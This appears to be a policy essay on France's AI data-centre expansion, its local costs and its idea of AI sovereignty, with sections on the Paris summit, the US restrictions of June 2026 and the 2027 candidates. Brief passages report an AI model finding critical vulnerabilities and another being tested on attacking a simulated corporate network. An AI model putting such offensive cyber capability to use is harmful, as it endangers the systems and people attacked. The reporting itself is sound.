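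Chang reports that officials and investors at Choose France also warned that grid constraints and permits could delay the projects. In response, the government points to the fast track and to Macron's 2022 promise that EDF would build up to 14 reactors. But SoftBank's three sites would need nearly twice the output of France's most modern nuclear plant, and none of the new reactors will be ready by 2031. This decade, the data centres will have to rely on existing plants and electricity that France now exports.

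### Local costs and who profits

Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, describes the dispute at Fouju. The local environmental group FNE 77 objects to pollution from 613 backup generators, which need regular testing, and fears that 680 cooling systems could release long-lasting chemicals. Residents worry about construction work and about new housing changing the village. About 100 people held a protest picnic in May. Blot writes in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données* that opponents had filed six legal challenges by October.

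The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, replied that the site is 2.8 kilometres from the village and would bring less traffic than the alternatives. He expects millions of euros in tax revenue each year for a municipality with an annual budget of €650,000. He acknowledged that no plan exists to reuse all the heat. The financial case for Fouju is strong, but neighbouring communities may share the disruption without getting the same income.

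The backers of the €50 billion project promise 300 to 500 jobs, or one for every €100 million to €167 million invested. Construction and suppliers add more jobs. Amazon estimates that its €6 billion plan will support an average of 5,271 full-time jobs a year in the local supply chain, but that figure includes work that ends when construction does.

French companies get part of the business. Eiffage built the Lisses site, Vinci builds for Data4, and data centres brought in a fifth of the electrical equipment maker Legrand's revenue in 2024. But the Observatoire des multinationales argues that American technology and finance companies benefit most. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites the parliamentary inquiry's finding that companies from outside Europe account for more than 90% of the power reserved for data-centre projects. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, deputies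 also heard when the inquiry presented its results that foreign cloud operators such as Digital Realty are exempt from France's digital services tax.

The government can answer that France needs the investment. Banque des Territoires' *Énergie, datacenters* (2026) summarises figures from the research firm Trendeo for the first half of 2026, when announcements of new factories were becoming scarce and data centres attracted the most investment. Without them, total investment would have been considerably lower. But a factory usually employs far more people for the same money, so data centres are a poor substitute if the aim is to create jobs.

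## The case for sovereignty and competitiveness, and its critics

Jobs are the weakest part of the government's case for data centres. Ministers rely more on the strategic argument that AI will become part of so much of the economy and the state that France cannot leave it to American and Chinese companies. They call the goal AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use and develop AI without depending on the decisions of foreign states or companies.

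### The government's argument

Macron made the case in English on the first day of the AI Action Summit. *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he asked the audience to choose Europe for their business. He promised to run AI projects the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame in five years: "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge." He also contrasted Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with France's nuclear electricity, which he said companies only need to plug into.

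The policy document *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (Gouvernement français, 2025) presents Mistral as proof that France can do more with less, and promises that the state will use its purchasing to support French AI companies. In *Osez l’IA* (Gouvernement français), a plan to spread AI through the economy, Éric Lombard, then the economy minister, wrote that France cannot delegate control of such an important technology.

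The premise is sound, since Europe has little of the world's computing power for AI. France has real advantages, but only a few. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told a National Assembly inquiry under oath on 12 May 2026 that talent was Europe's first asset and that it had few others, although France also has surplus electricity (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

Calls for simpler rules mix up French planning and permit law with the EU's AI Act. Planning and permit procedures do slow down data centres, but the case against the Act is less clear. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. During negotiations in 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead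 of binding rules for such models.

Horizons (2025), the party of former prime minister Édouard Philippe, blames excessive regulation for holding back breakthrough innovations in Europe. Yet Isabelle Rauch, who sits with the Horizons deputies, told the Assemblée nationale that the AI Act was one of France's assets and had become a global reference. Mensch listed heavier regulation among Europe's handicaps, but for Mistral he asked for customers, capital, faster permits and reserved electricity, so the AI Act is probably not the company's main problem.

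### From safety to investment at the Paris summit

The meeting where Macron spoke was the third in a series that Britain had launched to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration warning of potentially catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, including Mistral, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

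France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. The French programme had five themes: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety became part of "trust", and the investment announcements got much of the attention.

The organisers wanted to include more countries and cover more subjects. Most governments have no leading AI company to supervise, so they care more about jobs, their languages and access to computing. The organisers also wanted funded projects, such as the Current AI partnership. France was courting investors too, which would have been awkward at a conference about catastrophe.

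Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency at the next one. About 60 countries signed the final declaration, but Britain and the United States refused. Britain said the text did not do enough to address national security. By contrast, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned Europe against regulating too much.

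A broader agenda was defensible, since AI raises questions about work and culture, but France could have adopted one without dropping the safety work. Several companies had missed the deadline they accepted in Seoul, and checking on them would have taken up little of a two-day summit. France's choice was at least consistent with the position of its AI commission, which had already treated the most severe risks as hypothetical.

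### Four meanings of sovereignty

French politicians use "sovereignty" for four different things.

The location of a data centre determines which country's police can enter it and which government can cut its power, but it does not keep the data out of reach of foreign law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach those authorities without France's consent.

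Ownership determines who chooses the customers, who keeps the profits and which government can give the company orders.

Control of chip production matters mostly for expanding computing capacity. Nvidia designs its processors in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has, but it cannot add more or replace them.

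Controlling a model means being able to change it, withdraw it or refuse to serve someone. Most leading American developers keep their best models on servers they control. Others release "open-weight" models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. The developer cannot take back copies already downloaded.

Mistral's cloud service, Mistral Compute, does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Mistral and Nvidia announced it in June 2025, with plans for 18,000 of Nvidia's newest processors at a first site in the Essonne, south of Paris. The table compares it with the Fouju campus and an American model that a French company uses through an American cloud provider.

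| Test | Mistral Compute | Fouju campus | American model on an American cloud in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data centre stands | France | France | France |
| Who owns it | A French company with foreign shareholders | MGX of Abu Dhabi controls 70% | An American company |
| Who makes the chips | Nvidia | Nvidia is a partner in the project | Mostly American designers |
| Who controls the models | Mistral, for its own models | Depends on the customer | An American developer |

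Mistral's ownership only partly meets the goal of sovereignty. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, became its largest shareholder in September 2025 with about 11%, and American venture capital funds and Nvidia also hold shares. *IA*, a report in the French magazine Regards on a debate between the parties in September 2026, wrongly describes Mistral as bought by a Dutch fund. ASML is a manufacturer, not a fund, and holds only a minority stake.

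Mistral clearly depends on American chips. The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* reports that it has even taken on debt to buy Nvidia processors. But depending on a foreign supplier for equipment is less dangerous than depending on one for a daily service. If Washington stopped exports, the chips already in the Essonne would keep running, and France would have perhaps a few years to find others.

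### Does local capacity give France leverage?

Critics of Macron's approach say that relying on foreign money and American technology only shifts the dependence elsewhere. The Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle* records that after the Paris summit, Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, a deputy from Marine Le Pen's National Rally, mocked the president for begging the Emiratis and Canadians for €109 billion. The left-wing outlet Regards similarly argues that hosting other people's AI is not enough to master your own.

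Mensch wants more French data centres, but his figures give the critics some support. He told the inquiry that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year. He put electricity at roughly a tenth of the cost, which is plausible, since a year's electricity for one gigawatt would cost about €0.9 billion at €100 per megawatt-hour. Mensch argued that if Europe supplies only the energy, 90% of the value goes elsewhere and pays for other countries' research. This overstates the loss a little, because local firms also earn money from construction and maintenance. Still, nuclear power gives France electricity to sell but does not give it control over the data centres that use it.

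He nevertheless rejected the idea that sovereignty means doing without foreigners. When asked whether Europe could compete without depending on suppliers from outside Europe, he answered, "Obviously not." He sees sovereignty as leverage, arguing that Europe has nothing to bargain with if it imports all its digital services but can push back if it makes some of them and exports a few. He said Mistral earns about 75% of its revenue in Europe and also sells to the United States and Asia.

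The argument is right in principle, but France has little leverage so far. Mistral hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, and losing its services would hardly trouble the US government, so for now it is more useful to France as a fallback than as a threat. Europe's strongest leverage in AI is ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but the Dutch government issues its export licences.

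Mensch also has an interest in making the market look enormous. He predicted that within three or four years Europe would spend a tenth of its wage bill, about €1 trillion a year, on AI. He also said Europe would need 400 gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of 20 trillion. By his own estimate of revenue per gigawatt, 400 gigawatts would have to bring in about 8 trillion a year, eight times the spending he predicted. A market of 1 trillion would support about 50 gigawatts.

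He mainly asked governments to buy European AI, since public demand makes up nearly half of Europe's GDP. He wanted them to concentrate their orders on AI, where margins are high, instead of spreading subsidies across digital services. The French government accepts the general idea, but EU law forbids it to favour French bidders over other European ones for most public contracts, which is one reason French politicians talk about a European preference. This preference gives companies like Mistral predictable income, but the state may have to accept a weaker or more expensive product.

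### The American restrictions of June 2026

France saw this problem in practice in mid-June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

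The stated reason was cybersecurity. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model, Mythos, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Xavier Albertini, a Horizons deputy, dismissed this as a pretext for domination and told parliament that AI was now a weapon, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (2026). Security and domination may both have been motives. But the capability was real, and the earlier summits had been set up to discuss this kind of danger.

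The cut-off shows that control of the models can matter more than the other three tests. A French-owned data centre in France that had already bought its chips could have kept running Mistral's models, or any other model whose parameters it had downloaded, but not Anthropic's.

France was in a weak position even before the order. At Mensch's hearing a month earlier, inquiry chairman Philippe Latombe said that Vincent Strubel, head of the national cybersecurity agency, had not used Mythos himself. In a written question reproduced in the Assemblée nationale's *IA et souveraineté européenne*, the deputy Marietta Karamanli also warned that several European cyber-defence projects rely on non-European models.

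Open-weight models are only a partial solution to France's dependence on American AI. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Such a model is useful, and nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but a French ministry might not want to depend on Chinese software instead of American.

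Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries like France can control where models run, what data they use and who supervises them. Most cannot train models at the leaders' pace, because training costs keep rising quickly and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They recommend combining local capacity with negotiated guarantees of access.

At France's G7 summit in Evian, several countries asked the American commerce secretary for a "trusted partners" arrangement that would restore their access. The Next Web contrasts this private request with Europe's public talk of independence. But seeking access is compatible with pursuing independence, since a country with a usable alternative can negotiate better terms.

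### How France responded

On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI and a conversational assistant for one million public employees, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). The same day David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, set out the AI policy for the civil service. Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) reports that the state bars its employees from using tools like ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data, and requires them to use a French model. The state's digital directorate is a Mistral customer.

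The economy minister, Roland Lescure, presented these decisions to parliament as France's answer to Washington. He predicted that the restrictions would backfire because companies everywhere would learn to do without Mythos. He promised "intelligent" regulation and said that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace the American company Palantir with the French company ChapsVision. As evidence of France's reputation, he said that Americans name Europe third among the AI competitors they worry about, after China and the United States itself.

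The government can hardly have designed all this in the three days after the American decision, so the crisis probably helped it promote existing plans. The €655 million is also modest. At Mensch's price per gigawatt, it would buy about 15 megawatts of computing capacity.

The rules for civil servants may matter more. They give a French supplier steady demand and keep sensitive conversations away from American companies. But they could backfire if the assistant is noticeably worse than ChatGPT, because employees may then use their own phones, where the state has no control.

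### The candidates for 2027

Macron cannot run again in 2027. Five candidates to succeed him debated AI on the news channel BFMTV on 4 December 2026: Philippe, Le Pen, Gabriel Attal of Macron's party, the conservative Bruno Retailleau and the social democrat Raphaël Glucksmann. Loupia (2026) reports in *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* that all five want France to adopt "sovereign" AI but disagree on taxing it and on the EU's digital rules. According to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026), they also clashed over how to achieve sovereignty and what role Europe should play.

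Much of the debate was about the civil service. Retailleau believes AI could free up nearly 300,000 public-sector posts, according to LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). He would move 150,000 of them to front-line work and leave the other 150,000 vacant as people retire. Philippe wants a smaller reduction, and reorganisation in areas including the justice system. Le Pen said ministries had too little AI and that she wanted to make civil servants more productive without using this as a reason to dismiss them.

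Glucksmann accused his rivals of reviving obsessions that predate AI. He would use the time AI saves to improve contact between public services and citizens, and would raise money for the welfare system from AI and robots. The funding proposal addresses a real problem, since French social insurance depends heavily on contributions from wages. But a tax that made AI more expensive to use in France could slow the adoption that he and the others want.

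Retailleau devotes 56 pages of his programme to AI, and Philippe and Attal devote a chapter each. Linternaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie* (2026) finds only occasional statements or a few measures from the other candidates, including the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon and the conservative David Lisnard, who were both absent from the debate.

Party representatives had expressed some of the missing positions at an earlier debate in Marseille. Manuel Bompard, from Mélenchon's party, called for economic planning, public investment and research on future technologies such as quantum computing. Alexandre Loubet of the National Rally wanted France to specialise in fields where it is already strong, such as robotics. Sarah Knafo, of the far-right party Reconquête, thought AI could eliminate 800,000 public-sector posts, more than five times as many as Retailleau would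 leave vacant.

Regards observes that everyone there spoke of sovereignty, but some wanted to welcome the American giants and others wanted to break free of them. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, was one of the few to return to the subject of AI safety. He proposed an international scientific panel modelled on the one for climate, regular summits to agree on common rules, and an authority to evaluate the risks of AI systems.
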